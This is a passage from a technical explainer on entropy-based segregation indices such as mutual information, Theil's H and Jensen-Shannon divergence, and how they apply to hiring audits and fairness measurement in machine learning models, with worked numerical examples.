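Dividing by *p*(*g*) first leads to *h*(outcome) − *h*(outcome | group) instead. For the 100 hires, that is 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the job minus the 1.30 bits that remain once the person's sex is known. Knowing a person's job therefore reduces uncertainty about their sex by exactly as much as knowing their sex reduces uncertainty about their job. *Entropy-Based Segregation Indices* (Mora and Ruiz-Castillo, 2010) connects these two directions with two ideas of segregation, both of which *M* measures. In one, groups are spread unevenly over schools or jobs. In the other, the make-up of schools or jobs differs from that of the population.

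### Separating who gets hired from who gets which job

An applicant can learn the outcome in two steps, first whether the employer hired them and then, if so, for which job. The information about group adds up over the steps, which gives the chain rule:

*M*(group; outcome) = *M*(group; hired or not) + share hired × *M*(group; job, among those hired)

Rejected applicants add nothing in the second step because they have no job. For the invented employer, the first term is 0 because the selection rates are equal. The second is 0.25 × 0.286, so *M* over all 400 applicants is 0.071 bits, all from placement.

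Suppose another employer also hires 100 of its 400 applicants, but takes 60 men and 40 women. Among the hires of each sex, 50% become engineers, 30% go into sales and 20% become clerks. The placement term is 0, and the selection term is 0.0097 bits. This employer's impact ratio of 0.67 is below the four-fifths threshold, yet its *M* is about a seventh of the first employer's.

Publishing the two terms separately is safer than publishing only their sum. If the first employer hired 2.5% of its applicants instead of 25%, with the same split across jobs, the sum would drop from 0.071 to 0.007 bits, although the new staff would be just as segregated.

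Mora (2013), in *Implementing the Mutual Information Index in Stata*, describes a similar split in a study with Margareta Kreimer of how Austrian men and women divided work. Mora and Kreimer treated housekeeping as one more activity beside the paid occupations, much as "not hired" is one more column in the hiring table. Total *M* was 3% lower in 2010 than in 1995, though it was higher for several years in between. Its composition changed much more. In 1995, differences in economic activity and labor-market involvement, such as part-time work, accounted for 58% of the total, and differences in occupation among people with the same involvement accounted for 42%. By 2010 the figures were 47% and 53%. Women had moved into paid work, but the occupations of men and women had become more different.

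### From Chicago schools to penalties in machine learning

The economists Henri Theil and Anthony Finizza proposed the measure in 1971 to study racial segregation in Chicago's public schools. According to *Additively Decomposable Segregation Indexes*, by Mora and Ruiz-Castillo, Theil and Finizza measured how far each school's make-up departed from its district's and averaged the result over the district's schools, but never defined segregation for all the districts together. In 1975 Victor Fuchs suggested the same kind of formula for sex segregation in professional occupations.

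Mora and Ruiz-Castillo proved that comparing every small unit directly with the whole population gives the same total segregation as adding the segregation between large units to the average segregation within them. They applied this to the Spanish labor force in 1977 and 1992, with 29 occupations and 11 combinations of age and education. Men and women with more education were less segregated by occupation. But most of the segregation was within the age and education categories, so differences in schooling and age between working men and women could explain less than half of it.

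Machine learning researchers use *M* to change decisions as well as to describe them. In *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (2012), Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues called the mutual information between a model's decision and a sensitive attribute, such as sex, the "prejudice index". Training normally adjusts a model's weights to minimize its prediction error. They instead minimized the error plus a penalty, η × *M*, where the developer chooses η. When η is zero, training is unchanged. As η grows, the model's decisions depend less on the attribute, but the model loses some accuracy.

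The penalty pushes towards independence whether or not the groups are equally qualified, and it treats a gap in favor of women the same as a gap in favor of men. Kamishima and colleagues estimated *M* from each group's average predicted probability, which can miss gaps in who is selected. Suppose a model gives every woman a 40% chance of success, half of the men 70% and the other half 10%. The averages are equal, so the penalty is zero, but an employer who interviews everyone above 50% will interview half of the men and no women. No cutoff can produce a gap if the full distribution of scores is the same for both groups.

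Some later methods, such as *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020), estimate the penalty with a second model that predicts the group from the first model's output. The best possible predictor has an average surprise of *h*(group | output), and subtracting this from *h*(group) gives *M*. A weaker predictor has a higher average surprise, so the estimate of *M* is too low and a developer could wrongly conclude that the first model is fair.

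### The axioms that single out M

Many formulas equal zero under independence and rise as outcomes differ more between groups, so choosing one requires a further reason. Frankel and Volij (2011), in *Measuring school segregation*, set out conditions that a ranking from less to more segregated should satisfy and derived the formula from them. According to Mora's summary, *M* gives the only ranking that meets six conditions, apart from the trivial one that ranks all cases equally. The conditions concern racial groups and schools, but they also apply to applicants and jobs.

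Scale invariance and symmetry are hard to object to. Scale invariance means that an employer with 4,000 applicants is exactly as segregated as the invented employer with 400 if the proportions are the same. Symmetry means that swapping the labels "men" and "women" doesn't change the measured segregation.

The independence axiom (unrelated to the independence of group and outcome) requires that if one part of an organization becomes more segregated, with its numbers of men and women and the rest of the organization unchanged, the whole organization becomes more segregated too. Suppose a company has two offices. The first has two jobs, each held by 40 women and 10 men, and the second has a third job, held by 20 women and 80 men. The first office then rearranges its staff so that one job has 45 women and 5 men and the other has 35 women and 15 men. *M* for the company rises from 0.278 to 0.301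 bits. The dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two groups' job shares, stays at 0.6 because women are still overrepresented in both of the first office's jobs.

Under the unit division property, splitting a job category in two never lowers segregation, and leaves it unchanged if both parts have the same mix of groups. The invented employer hired 15 men and 15 women for sales. If that category is split into business sales, with 12 men and 3 women, and shop sales, with 3 men and 12 women, *M* among the hires rises from 0.286 to 0.369 bits. If each part had equal numbers of men and women, *M* would stay at 0.286 bits.

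The group division property is the corresponding condition for people. If women under 40 and women over 40 have identical job distributions, listing them as separate groups must not change measured segregation. The last condition, continuity, requires that if one employer is more segregated than another, a small enough change in the shares does not reverse their order.

The proof applies only to rankings, so it does not favor *M* over *M* squared, which puts all cases in the same order. Its conclusion also depends on accepting the axioms, which are partly value judgments. Frankel and Volij use other axioms to single out a different family, the Atkinson indices, for a fixed number of groups. *A Defense of an Entropy Based Index of Multigroup Segregation* (Mora and Ruiz-Castillo, 2008) explains that those indices stay constant when a group grows without changing its distribution over schools.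 *M* does not have this property. An analyst who considers it essential for comparing employers with different applicant pools has a good reason to reject *M*.

### Splitting M by job family or by combined groups

What distinguishes *M* from its own square is that its parts add up. If an employer sorts its jobs into families,

*M* = *M* between families + Σ (family's share of people) × *M* within the family

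Suppose the invented employer groups its jobs into a technical family (engineers) and a commercial family (sales and clerical staff). Technical hires are 30 men and 5 women, and commercial hires are 20 men and 45 women. *M* between the two families is 0.214 bits. *M* within the commercial family is 0.110 bits, and that family has 65% of the hires. The total is 0.214 + 0.65 × 0.110, or 0.286 bits as before, and three-quarters of it comes from differences between the families. In the same way, Frankel and Volij attributed 33% of segregation in American schools to differences between districts of the same city.

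If the commercial family kept its 20 men and 45 women but had the same mix in sales as in clerical work, *M* would fall by exactly 0.072 bits, the within-family part, and only the between-family part would remain. But Mora and Ruiz-Castillo point out that *M* would not necessarily fall by 0.214 if the two families had the same mix of men and women, because moving people between families also changes the mix inside them. For a similar reason, they warn against blaming a single school for its share of the total. The same caution applies to a single job, because hiring more women as engineers changes the overall mix with which every other job is compared.

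*M* also splits by group. Write *M*(race and sex) for the mutual information between outcomes and combined groups such as Black women. Then

*M*(race and sex) = *M*(sex) + average *M*(race) within each sex

and the same holds with race and sex exchanged. This helps with the earlier example of an employer that selects 40% of Black women but 50% or 60% of each other subgroup. Sex alone gives 0.0018 bits and race alone another 0.0018, but the four combined groups give 0.0200. Separate comparisons by race and by sex therefore miss 82% of the dependence.

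Mora reports the same calculation for occupations in the 2001 census of England and Wales, from a study with Daniel Guinea-Martín and Javier Ruiz-Castillo that used two sexes and seven ethnic groups. Sex alone accounted for about 93% of the combined total, and ethnicity added the other 7%. In areas where minorities were concentrated, ethnicity added 13.5%.

The study also calculated an interaction, which is the total minus what ethnicity adds to sex and minus what sex adds to ethnicity. It was slightly negative, and Mora interprets this as ethnicity weakening the segregating effect of sex, contrary to theories of intersectionality. The negative sign doesn't support that interpretation. In the example of the four groups, the interaction is also negative, at −0.016 bits, although Black women's low selection rate shows up only when race and sex are combined. If men and women are equally common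 in every ethnic group, the interaction can never be positive. The interaction's small size, less than 1% of the total, is better evidence for Mora's conclusion, but an average over the whole workforce can be tiny even when a small group faces a large disadvantage.

### Dividing M by an entropy

*M* has no fixed upper limit that applies to every table. It cannot exceed the entropy of the groups or the entropy of the outcomes, whichever is smaller, so many analysts divide it by one of them to get a number between 0 and 1. Theil's *H* uses the group entropy. These are the results for the invented employer's 100 hires:

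| Divisor | Size of divisor | Result | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group entropy (Theil's *H*) | 1 bit | 0.286 | No job has people from more than one group |
| Outcome entropy | 1.58 bits | 0.181 | Everyone in a group has the same job |
| Geometric mean of the two | 1.26 bits | 0.227 | Each group has one job to itself |
| Logarithm of the number of groups or jobs, whichever is smaller | 1 bit | 0.286 | *M* is as large as any table of that size allows |

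*H* is the easiest to interpret, since it means that knowing a person's job removes 28.6% of the uncertainty about their sex. But it can rank cases differently from *M*. Suppose one company has 50 men in one job and 50 women in another, while a second has 99 men in one job and one woman in another. *H* is 1 for both, but *M* is 1 bit for the first and only 0.08 for the second. Mora and Ruiz-Castillo prefer *M* here, citing an argument by the economist Charles Clotfelter about contact between groups. Merging the two jobs would greatly change the mix of colleagues for everyone in the first company, but would hardly change it for the average person in the second. This argument is persuasive for schools, where contact is often the aim, but less so for hiring, because a company that keeps women out of a job is not much better if it has attracted only one woman.

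The two measures can also move in opposite directions over time. Mora and Ruiz-Castillo found that *M* for racial segregation in American public schools, mostly in urban areas, rose from 0.63 to 0.71 bits between 1989 and 2005, while *H* fell from 0.43 to 0.41. *H* fell because White students' share of enrollment dropped from 65% to 52%, which raised the group entropy by a larger percentage than *M* rose.

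*H* also fails the group division property. If the employer lists its 50 female hires as two groups of 25 with the same job distribution, *M* is still 0.286, but the group entropy rises from 1 to 1.5 bits, so *H* falls to 0.191. An employer could lower its *H* just by recording finer categories.

For one employer with a given set of applicants, *H* splits by combined groups as well as *M* does, and each part is the same percentage of the total. Splitting *H* is a problem when the analyst compares employers or years with different group shares. Mora and Ruiz-Castillo also object that *H* does not split cleanly by combined groups. In their example, segregation between white and Asian students accounts for 0.035 of a city's *H*, but removing it lowers *H* by 0.071. The figures differ because Mora and Ruiz-Castillo remove the segregation by tripling the number of Asian students. If the same students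 were spread evenly instead, *H* would fall by exactly 0.035.

Dividing mutual information by the outcome entropy can give a value far below 1 even under complete segregation. Mora and Ruiz-Castillo overlook this when they write that the result reaches 1 whenever no school mixes racial groups, which is true only if each group has a single school. In their 2005 data, the entropy of schools was almost nine times the entropy of racial groups, so the result could not have exceeded 0.115. A large employer with two sexes and hundreds of job titles would have the same problem. Kamishima and colleagues divide by the geometric mean of the group and outcome entropies, which treats group and outcome alike, but the result still depends partly on how finely the table divides jobs.

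The last row divides *M* by a logarithm that depends only on the size of the contingency table. Fuentealba-Chaura, Guinea-Martin and colleagues, in *mutualinf*, applied this to 287,546 Chilean students in three socioeconomic groups. *M* between group and school was 0.288 bits, or 18% of the maximum of 1.585. Dividing doesn't change the ranking of tables that have the same number of groups and at least as many schools as groups, because they share a divisor. The researchers warn that the result can no longer be split exactly by combined groups, because the divisor changes with the number of groups.

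### Are bits too hard to interpret?

Mutual information is harder for most people to interpret than a selection-rate ratio, because 0.0097 bits is harder to picture than an employer hiring women at two-thirds of the men's rate. People have made this complaint since the measure was first used in policy. *An Investigation of Alternative Measures of School Segregation* (Zoloth, 1974) used data from 2,393 American school districts to compare the information measure with the dissimilarity index and a measure based on squared deviations. Zoloth acknowledged that the information measure was harder to calculate and understand intuitively, but still recommended it.

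One of Zoloth's reasons for favoring *M* was that it depends on the whole distribution and falls most when the most lopsided units become more balanced. If the invented employer moves one woman from clerical work to engineering, *M* among its hires falls by 0.025 bits. The tenth such move lowers it by only 0.013 bits, whereas each move lowers the dissimilarity index by 0.02. Zoloth argued that a policy measure should reward the early steps more. That is a defensible view about incentives, but it does not make values in bits easier to interpret.

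Benchmarks help more. Consider a company with two equally large jobs and equal numbers of men and women, where one job is mostly male and the other is its mirror image:

| Split in each job | *M* |
|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.03 bits |
| 70/30 | 0.12 bits |
| 80/20 | 0.28 bits |
| 90/10 | 0.53 bits |
| 100/0 | 1 bit |

At 0.286 bits, the invented employer's hires are about as segregated as those at a company with an 80/20 split. Someone guessing the sex of each hire would be right half the time without knowing the job, and 75% of the time after learning it.

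Bits also have a statistical meaning. Mora and Ruiz-Castillo note that *M* rises and falls with the likelihood-ratio test, a standard test of whether two variables are related. The 100 hires at 0.286 bits each provide 28.6 bits of evidence, which means that the hiring pattern is about 2^28.6, or 400 million, times as probable under the observed job shares for men and women as under independence. (This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the job shares come from the same data, and *M* tends to come out too high in small samples.)

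These translations work well for placement but badly for selection when few applicants are hired. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and the employer hires 200 men and no women. *M* is 0.010 bits, about the same as for the employer that hired 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women. Theil's *H* has the same problem. Because 99% of applicants were rejected, and a rejection reveals almost nothing about an applicant's sex, the outcome removes only 1% of the uncertainty about sex. That figure is accurate, but it doesn't show that no women were hired. An audit that reports *M* for a competitive job therefore needs to include the selection rates as well.

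## Jensen-Shannon divergence and other distances between job distributions

Another way to measure placement is to calculate the distance between two groups' job distributions. The invented employer's male hires split 60/30/10 across engineering, sales and clerical work, and its female hires split 10/30/60. One of the best-known formulas for this distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), equals mutual information if each group is weighted in proportion to its size.

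### Kullback-Leibler divergence and its two defects

JSD builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how badly one group's job shares predict the other group's jobs. If a job employs a share *p* of the men and a share *q* of the women, then

KL(men ‖ women) = Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*)

KL is the extra surprise, in bits per man, from predicting men's jobs with the women's shares instead of the men's. For the invented employer, engineering contributes 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.1) = 1.55 bits, sales contributes nothing and clerical work contributes −0.26 bits, so KL is 1.29 bits.

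KL(women ‖ men) is also 1.29 bits, but only because the two distributions are mirror images. If men split 50/50 between two jobs and women split 90/10, KL(men ‖ women) is 0.74 bits and KL(women ‖ men) is 0.53 bits. An auditor would have to choose which sex to use as the benchmark, and an employer would have a reason to prefer the direction that gives the smaller number.

The other, worse defect is that KL(men ‖ women) is infinite whenever a job has men but no women. Suppose the employer had hired its five female engineers as clerks instead, so that the women split 0/30/70. The divergence would be infinite, but moving one woman back to engineering would lower it to 2.67 bits. Analysts sometimes replace a zero with a tiny share, but the result then depends on the share they choose, with 0.001 giving about 5.3 bits and 0.000001 about 11.2. Jobs with no women, or no members of a small ethnic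 group, are common enough to make this a serious problem.

*Measuring Segregation Using Stata* (Gradín, 2014) places both directions of KL in the generalized entropy family of segregation indices. A parameter α sets how much weight an index gives to different parts of the distribution, and α = 0 and α = 1 give the two directions of KL. The index is guaranteed to be finite only when α is strictly between 0 and 1, and it is symmetric in the two groups only when α = 0.5.

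### Comparing each group with the average

Jianhua Lin's 1991 paper *Divergence Measures Based on the Shannon Entropy* offered a different repair. Instead of comparing the men with the women directly, JSD compares each group with the average of the two distributions and then averages the results:

JSD = ½ KL(men ‖ average) + ½ KL(women ‖ average)

The average distribution for the invented employer is 35/30/35. The men's divergence from it is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.35) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.35) = 0.286 bits. The women's is the same, so JSD is also 0.286 bits.

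Swapping the groups does not change JSD. It is also never infinite, because the average contains at least half of each group's share in every job. The ratio inside the logarithm therefore cannot exceed 2, and its logarithm cannot exceed 1 bit. JSD is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if no job employs both men and women. If the employer had no female engineers, JSD would be 0.483 bits, compared with 0.421 if it had one.

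Expanding the logarithms gives an equivalent formula that works for any number of groups. If *w* is a group's weight, and the weights add up to 1, then

JSD = *h*(weighted average of the distributions) − Σ *w* *h*(group's distribution)

The maximum is the entropy of the weights, which is 1 bit for two equally weighted groups and 1.58 bits for three.

JSD is still not a distance in the everyday sense, because going through a third distribution can give a smaller total than going directly between two. Suppose one group holds only engineering jobs, another only clerical jobs, and a third is split evenly between them. JSD is 1 bit between the first two groups but only 0.311 between either of them and the third, so the two steps add up to 0.622. Taking square roots fixes this. Each step becomes 0.558, and the total of 1.116 exceeds the direct distance of 1. *A new metric for probability distributions*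 (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) introduced a metric that equals this square root up to a constant factor. The square root is the better choice for clustering employers or mapping them by similarity, but it has no obvious advantage for reporting a single gap.

### Why the weighted version is mutual information

Let each group's weight be its share of the people in the table, *p*(*g*). The proof then takes three steps:

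1. The weighted average of the groups' distributions is the overall distribution of outcomes, because Σ *p*(*g*) *p*(*o* | *g*) = *p*(*o*). The first term of JSD is therefore *h*(outcome).
2. The second term, Σ *p*(*g*) *h*(outcome | *g*), is by definition *h*(outcome | group).
3. So JSD = *h*(outcome) − *h*(outcome | group) = *M*.

The same argument works with groups and jobs exchanged. *Multiscalarity in Socio-Spatial Segregation* (2025) applies this version to neighborhoods. When a region is split into smaller areas, learning which area a resident lives in reduces uncertainty about the resident's group by exactly the JSD between the areas' demographic make-ups, with each area weighted by its population. In hiring, *M* is therefore also the JSD between the jobs' demographic make-ups.

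People have repeatedly rediscovered such connections. In *Measuring Diversity and Segregation with Convex Functions*, Chodrow (2026) quotes a complaint from 1955 that segregation indices had relationships nobody had noticed, and knows of two cases in the past ten years in which an existing measure appeared as new under another name. Chodrow defines segregation as the diversity of the whole population minus the average diversity of its parts. Using entropy to measure diversity gives *M*.

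This definition gives the right total but can mislead about individual jobs. Suppose a company has 80 men and 20 women, with 4 men and 16 women in one job and 76 men and 4 women in the other. The mostly female job has the same entropy as the company, because an 80/20 split has the same entropy whichever sex is in the majority. Subtracting entropies therefore attributes none of the segregation to that job, even though its proportions of men and women are the reverse of the company's.

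| | Mostly female job | Mostly male job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in entropy | 0 | 0.348 | 0.348 bits |
| KL from the company's mix | 0.240 | 0.108 | 0.348 bits |

The second row averages each job's KL from the company's overall mix, weighted by the job's share of staff. Chodrow proves that, for entropy, KL is the only function that can express the total as this kind of weighted average in every case. No job's contribution is negative, and it is zero only if the job's mix matches the company's. KL is always finite here because the company's mix includes everyone in every job.

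*The Divergence Index* (2015) raises this problem as an objection to Theil's *H*. It says *H* measures relative homogeneity, not segregation, because *H* compares the diversity of each area with that of the region instead of comparing the group shares of the two. The objection holds for the scores of single areas or jobs but not for the total, because the two rows of the table have the same sum.

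*From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition* (2025) derives *M* separately from divergence between demographic make-ups, from loss of diversity, and from association between group and place. The second derivation requires a diversity measure that splits into parts between and within larger groups, and only Shannon entropy does. But the paper describes *M*, like every other index, as encoding a single notion of segregation. Chodrow goes further and advises against looking for one best index.

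### Equal weights in common software

Much software computes JSD with equal weights, whatever the sizes of the groups. SciPy, a widely used scientific library for Python, weights the two distributions equally. Amazon's bias-checking tool, SageMaker Clarify, also gives the outcomes of the two demographic groups it compares a weight of one half each, according to Amazon's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence (JS)*. Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

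Equal weights make no difference for the invented employer, which hired 50 men and 50 women. Suppose instead that it had hired 90 men and 10 women with the same job distributions, so that it had 54 male engineers and 1 female engineer. Equal-weight JSD would still be 0.286 bits, but *M* would drop to 0.111 bits, because a hire's sex would be much less uncertain to begin with and knowing the job could remove less uncertainty. Equal-weight JSD measures how much a person's job would reveal about their sex if a fair coin decided whether to draw a man or a woman.

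Equal weights seem better for comparing employers whose applicants or staff have different demographic mixes, because the result depends only on how each group spreads over the jobs, whereas *M* also depends on the groups' relative sizes. However, equal weights make the result depend on how the analyst divides people into groups. Splitting the 50 female hires into two groups of 25 with identical job distributions gives women two-thirds of the total weight and lowers JSD from 0.286 to 0.257 bits, but leaves *M* unchanged.

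The tools also report the result on different scales. Amazon's formula uses natural logarithms, so its maximum is about 0.69, and the invented employer scores 0.198. SciPy also uses natural logarithms by default but returns the square root, which is 0.445 for the same employer. Readers can't interpret "a Jensen-Shannon score of 0.4" in an audit unless the audit states the logarithm's base, the weights and whether the score is a square root.

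### Three older indices as distances

Several segregation indices are distances between the same two job distributions. Most belong to a family called *f*-divergences, which *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026) uses to compare the output of generative models with their targets. An *f*-divergence takes the ratio of the two groups' shares in each job, applies a convex function that is zero when the ratio is 1, and averages the results using one group's shares as weights. The choice of function determines how much a job with unequal shares adds to the divergence.

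The dissimilarity index, *D*, is what statisticians call the total variation distance:

*D* = ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

For the invented employer, *D* is ½ × (0.5 + 0 + 0.5) = 0.50. Half of the women, or 25 people, would have to change jobs for women to have the same job distribution as men. *D* is also the largest gap between the share of men and the share of women in any set of jobs. Here, engineering alone has a gap that large, with 60% of the men and 10% of the women working in it.

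Moving 25 women from clerical work to engineering would leave the employer with 60 engineers and 10 clerks, which may not be what it needs. Gradín lists a variant by Karmel and MacLachlan that multiplies *D* by twice the product of the two groups' shares of the workforce. The result, 0.25, is the share of all hires who would have to move if the number of hires in each job stayed the same. In effect, 12.5 men and 12.5 women would swap jobs.

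The Square Root index adds up the overlap between the groups, where a job's overlap is the geometric mean of the two shares, and subtracts the total from 1:

Square Root = 1 − Σ √(*p* *q*)

Engineering and clerical work each have an overlap of √(0.6 × 0.1) = 0.245, and sales has 0.3. The total is 0.790, so the index is 0.210. An index of 0 means complete overlap, and 1 means no overlap. The index is the square of the Hellinger distance, another standard distance between distributions, and a quarter of the generalized entropy index with α = 0.5. It therefore avoids both defects of KL without using an average distribution, but it is harder than *D* to convert into a number of people.

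The Isolation index measures how much more often men than women work alongside men. Three-fifths of the invented employer's male hires work in engineering, which is 86% male, so the average man's job is 67.9% male. The average woman's job is 32.1% male. The difference, 0.357, is the Isolation index. If *π* is a job's share of all hires and *P* is the men's share of all hires, the same index is

Isolation = *P*(1 − *P*) Σ (*p* − *q*)² / *π*

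This is a chi-square-type distance because it squares each gap and divides the square by the size of the job. The ordinary chi-square statistic for the 100 hires is 35.7, and dividing it by 100 gives the index.

*The Isolation index* (Lasso de la Vega and Volij, 2025) lists several other names and formulas for this index, including "eta squared" and the variance ratio. With men coded as 1 and women as 0, job explains 35.7% of the variance in sex. Chodrow gets almost the same measure by replacing entropy with the Simpson index, the probability that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups. With two groups, the resulting loss of diversity is the Isolation index times 2*P*(1 − *P*).

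The Isolation index depends on group sizes, as *M* does:

| Measure | 50 men, 50 women | 90 men, 10 women |
|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity index (*D*) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square Root index | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| JSD with equal weights | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Mutual information (*M*) | 0.286 | 0.111 |
| Isolation index | 0.357 | 0.191 |

All five measures can range from 0 to 1 for two groups of equal size, but 0.3 on one is not comparable to 0.3 on another. *M* and the Isolation index are the most closely related. When every job's mix is close to the overall mix, *M* is approximately 0.72 times the Isolation index. Endres and Schindelin note a similar approximate relationship between their metric and the square root of the chi-square distance.

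### The axioms behind the Isolation index

Economists increasingly use the Isolation index, although for a long time nobody had worked out which principles lead to it. Lasso de la Vega and Volij proved that, for two groups, the Isolation index gives the only ranking that satisfies five axioms. The Square Root index and Theil's *H* also satisfy four of them: symmetry, scale invariance, unit division and independence. *M* meets conditions close to these four.

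The fifth axiom, relative exposure, concerns companies with two jobs, one that only women hold and one that is mixed. All the men are in the mixed job, so women's share of that job measures men's actual exposure to women. Men's potential exposure, which they would have if the company were fully integrated, is women's share of the whole company. The axiom requires two such companies to count as equally segregated if they have the same ratio of actual to potential exposure.

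Suppose one company has 60 men and 20 women in its mixed job and 40 women in its all-female job. Women make up 25% of the workers in the mixed job and 50% of the company, so the ratio is one half. A second company has 180 men and 20 women in its mixed job and 25 women in its all-female job. Women make up 10% of the workers in the mixed job and 20% of the company, so the ratio is again one half. The Isolation index is 0.5 for both companies.

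The two companies may not be equally segregated. In the first company, 67% of women work in the all-female job, compared with 56% in the second, and these percentages are also the values of *D*. *M* and *H* are also higher for the first company. Relative exposure is a reasonable axiom for someone who cares about contact between colleagues, but less reasonable for someone who cares about which jobs are open to women.

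Lasso de la Vega and Volij's proof shows that, under the axioms, any organization is as segregated as a mixture of two extremes, one in which nobody shares a job with the other group and one in which every job has the same group proportions as the whole organization. The index is the share of the mixture that is fully segregated. The invented employer's index is 0.357, so it is as segregated as a company in which 35.7% of the staff work in single-sex jobs and everyone else works in jobs that are half male and half female.

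### What to compare a group with

Every distance needs something to measure from. Comparing men's job distribution with women's needs no outside benchmark, but many audits know only the make-up of the people selected, such as 30 men and 5 women hired as engineers. They then have to compare that make-up with a reference, and the choice can matter much more than the choice of formula:

| Reference for the 35 engineers | Men in the reference | Equal-weight JSD |
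|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.110 bits |
| Labor market (invented) | 75% | 0.013 bits |
| Applicants, if 120 men and 20 women applied | 86% | 0 bits |

Using the applicant pool as the reference tests whether the employer selected independently of sex, but it ignores any effect of recruitment on who applied. A labor-market reference can reveal that effect if the analyst can identify the people who could do the job and would consider it. A reference with equal shares of men and women tests for equal representation rather than independence.

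Vérine and colleagues draw a similar distinction for generative models between representing every group equally and matching the group shares of a target population. In one of their data sets, about 75% of the Wikipedia biographies are of men. A model that writes new biographies in the same proportion meets the matching criterion but not the equal-representation criterion. They also show that a model can meet both criteria and still represent one group much less accurately than another.

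Where a correct answer exists, it can serve as the reference. Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, gave language models sentences about two workers in which a pronoun revealed the sex of one of them. The models had to choose between "male", "female" and "not specified". The researchers measured a part of the JSD between the model's probabilities and a distribution that puts all the probability on the correct answer, then compared the results for men and women. For the research model Pythia-6.9b, stopping training early would have reduced the difference between the sexes from 0.73 to 0.05, but lowered accuracy on a separate language test by 1.7%. A hiring audit could use this method only if the auditors knew who should have been hired.

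The choice of reference distribution can decide the result. For example, in *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested four vision-language models, which match pictures to text. For each of 33 healthcare jobs, they entered a phrase such as "Photo of a dentist" and took the 100 best-matching faces from FairFace, a set of 108,501 images labeled by gender, race and age. Their bias score was the JSD between the make-up of those 100 faces and equal shares: one half for each gender, one-seventh for each of seven racial groups, and one-third for each of three age bands (0–19, 20–49 and 50 or over). They concluded that age bias was the dominant kind across all four models.

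That conclusion depends heavily on the reference. Averaged over the four models, the faces retrieved for "surgeon" were 68% male, and 4.5% were under 20, 79.5% were aged 20 to 49 and 16% were 50 or over. Calculated from these averages, the score is 0.024 bits for gender and 0.182 bits for age. But under this reference, a third of the surgeons returned by an unbiased search would be under 20. If the reference were instead a hospital workforce with 1% of its staff under 20, 69% aged 20 to 49 and 30% aged 50 or over, the age score would fall to 0.027 bits, about the same as the gender score. People under 20 would also count as overrepresented instead of underrepresented.

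For a search tool, the closest equivalent of an applicant pool is the image collection. If it contains more faces aged 20 to 49 than in either of the other bands, even picking images at random would tend to produce a positive age score. Comparing the age shares in the results with those in the collection would separate the models' effect from that of the collection's age mix.

The number of categories also affects the scores. Siddiqui and colleagues give the upper limit as log 2, which is 1 bit, but no set of faces can reach it when the reference distribution gives each category an equal share. If all 100 faces belonged to one category, the score would be 0.311 bits for gender, 0.459 for age and 0.689 for race. The faces retrieved for "nurse" were 96% female, for a gender score of 0.216 bits, and 84.5% were aged 20 to 49, for an age score of 0.211 bits. The two scores are almost equal, but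 the gender score is 70% of its maximum and the age score only 46%.

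## When the measures agree and when they rank cases differently

The indices of placement described so far, from the dissimilarity index (*D*) to mutual information (*M*), all equal zero when men and women have the same job distribution. For nearly all of them, merging two job categories cannot raise the index. These two properties largely explain why the indices rank many pairs of employers the same way. For other pairs, which employer looks worse depends on the index used.

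### Merging job categories

The invented employer hired 30 men and 5 women as engineers, 15 men and 15 women for sales, and 5 men and 30 women as clerks. The effect of merging two of these jobs depends on which two:

| Job categories | *D* | Square Root | *M* | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate jobs | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.286 | 0.357 |
| Sales merged with engineering | 0.50 | 0.155 | 0.214 | 0.275 |
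| Clerical work merged with engineering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Merging engineers and clerks gives a category of 35 men and 35 women, and sales already has equal numbers, so every index falls to zero although nobody has changed jobs. Merging sales with engineering instead leaves *D* at 0.50, because *D* falls only if the merged jobs have gaps in opposite directions that can cancel. The other three indices fall, but not to zero, because the merged category hides the difference between a job that is 86% male and one that is half male.

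Merging job categories cannot raise these indices, because a person's detailed job determines their broader category and so is at least as informative about their sex. Two employers' scores are therefore comparable only if both sort their jobs in the same way. For the same reason, the ten broad categories of the EEO-1 form can understate how segregated a workforce is by job title, but cannot overstate it.

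Dividing *M* by the entropy of the outcomes breaks this rule. For the invented employer, merging two of the three jobs, sales and engineering, raises that ratio from 0.181 to 0.229, because it lowers the entropy of the jobs by a larger percentage than it lowers *M*. An employer could look more segregated on this measure by recording less detail, which is a good reason not to use it for comparisons.

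Selection-rate ratios respond differently to merging job categories. If all 200 men and 200 women applied for every job, women's selection rate was 0.17 times the men's for engineering and 6 times the men's for clerical work. The ratio for a merged category always lies between the ratios for its parts, and merging these two gives a ratio of exactly 1.

### Segregation curves

Sociologists have used segregation curves since at least 1955 to compare whole distributions without first choosing an index. The invented employer's jobs, ordered from least male to most male, are clerical work, sales and engineering. The curve plots the cumulative share of men (vertical axis) against the cumulative share of women (horizontal axis) in that order. Clerical work has 60% of the women and 10% of the men, and clerical work and sales together have 90% of the women and 40% of the men. The curve therefore joins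 the points (0, 0), (60, 10), (90, 40) and (100, 100) with straight lines.

If men and women had the same job distribution, the curve would be the diagonal. If no job employed both sexes, the curve would run along the bottom of the graph and then straight up the right-hand side. *D* is the largest vertical gap between the diagonal and the curve, here 50 percentage points. The Gini index, another common measure, is twice the area between them, here 0.65.

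The segregation curve is adapted from the Lorenz curve, which is used to study income inequality and shows what share of all income the poorest 10%, 20% and so on of the population receive. A segregation curve treats the women as the population and the men as the income, so a woman is "poor" if few men share her job. Under the Lorenz criterion, one employer is more segregated than another if its curve lies below the other's in at least one place and never above it.

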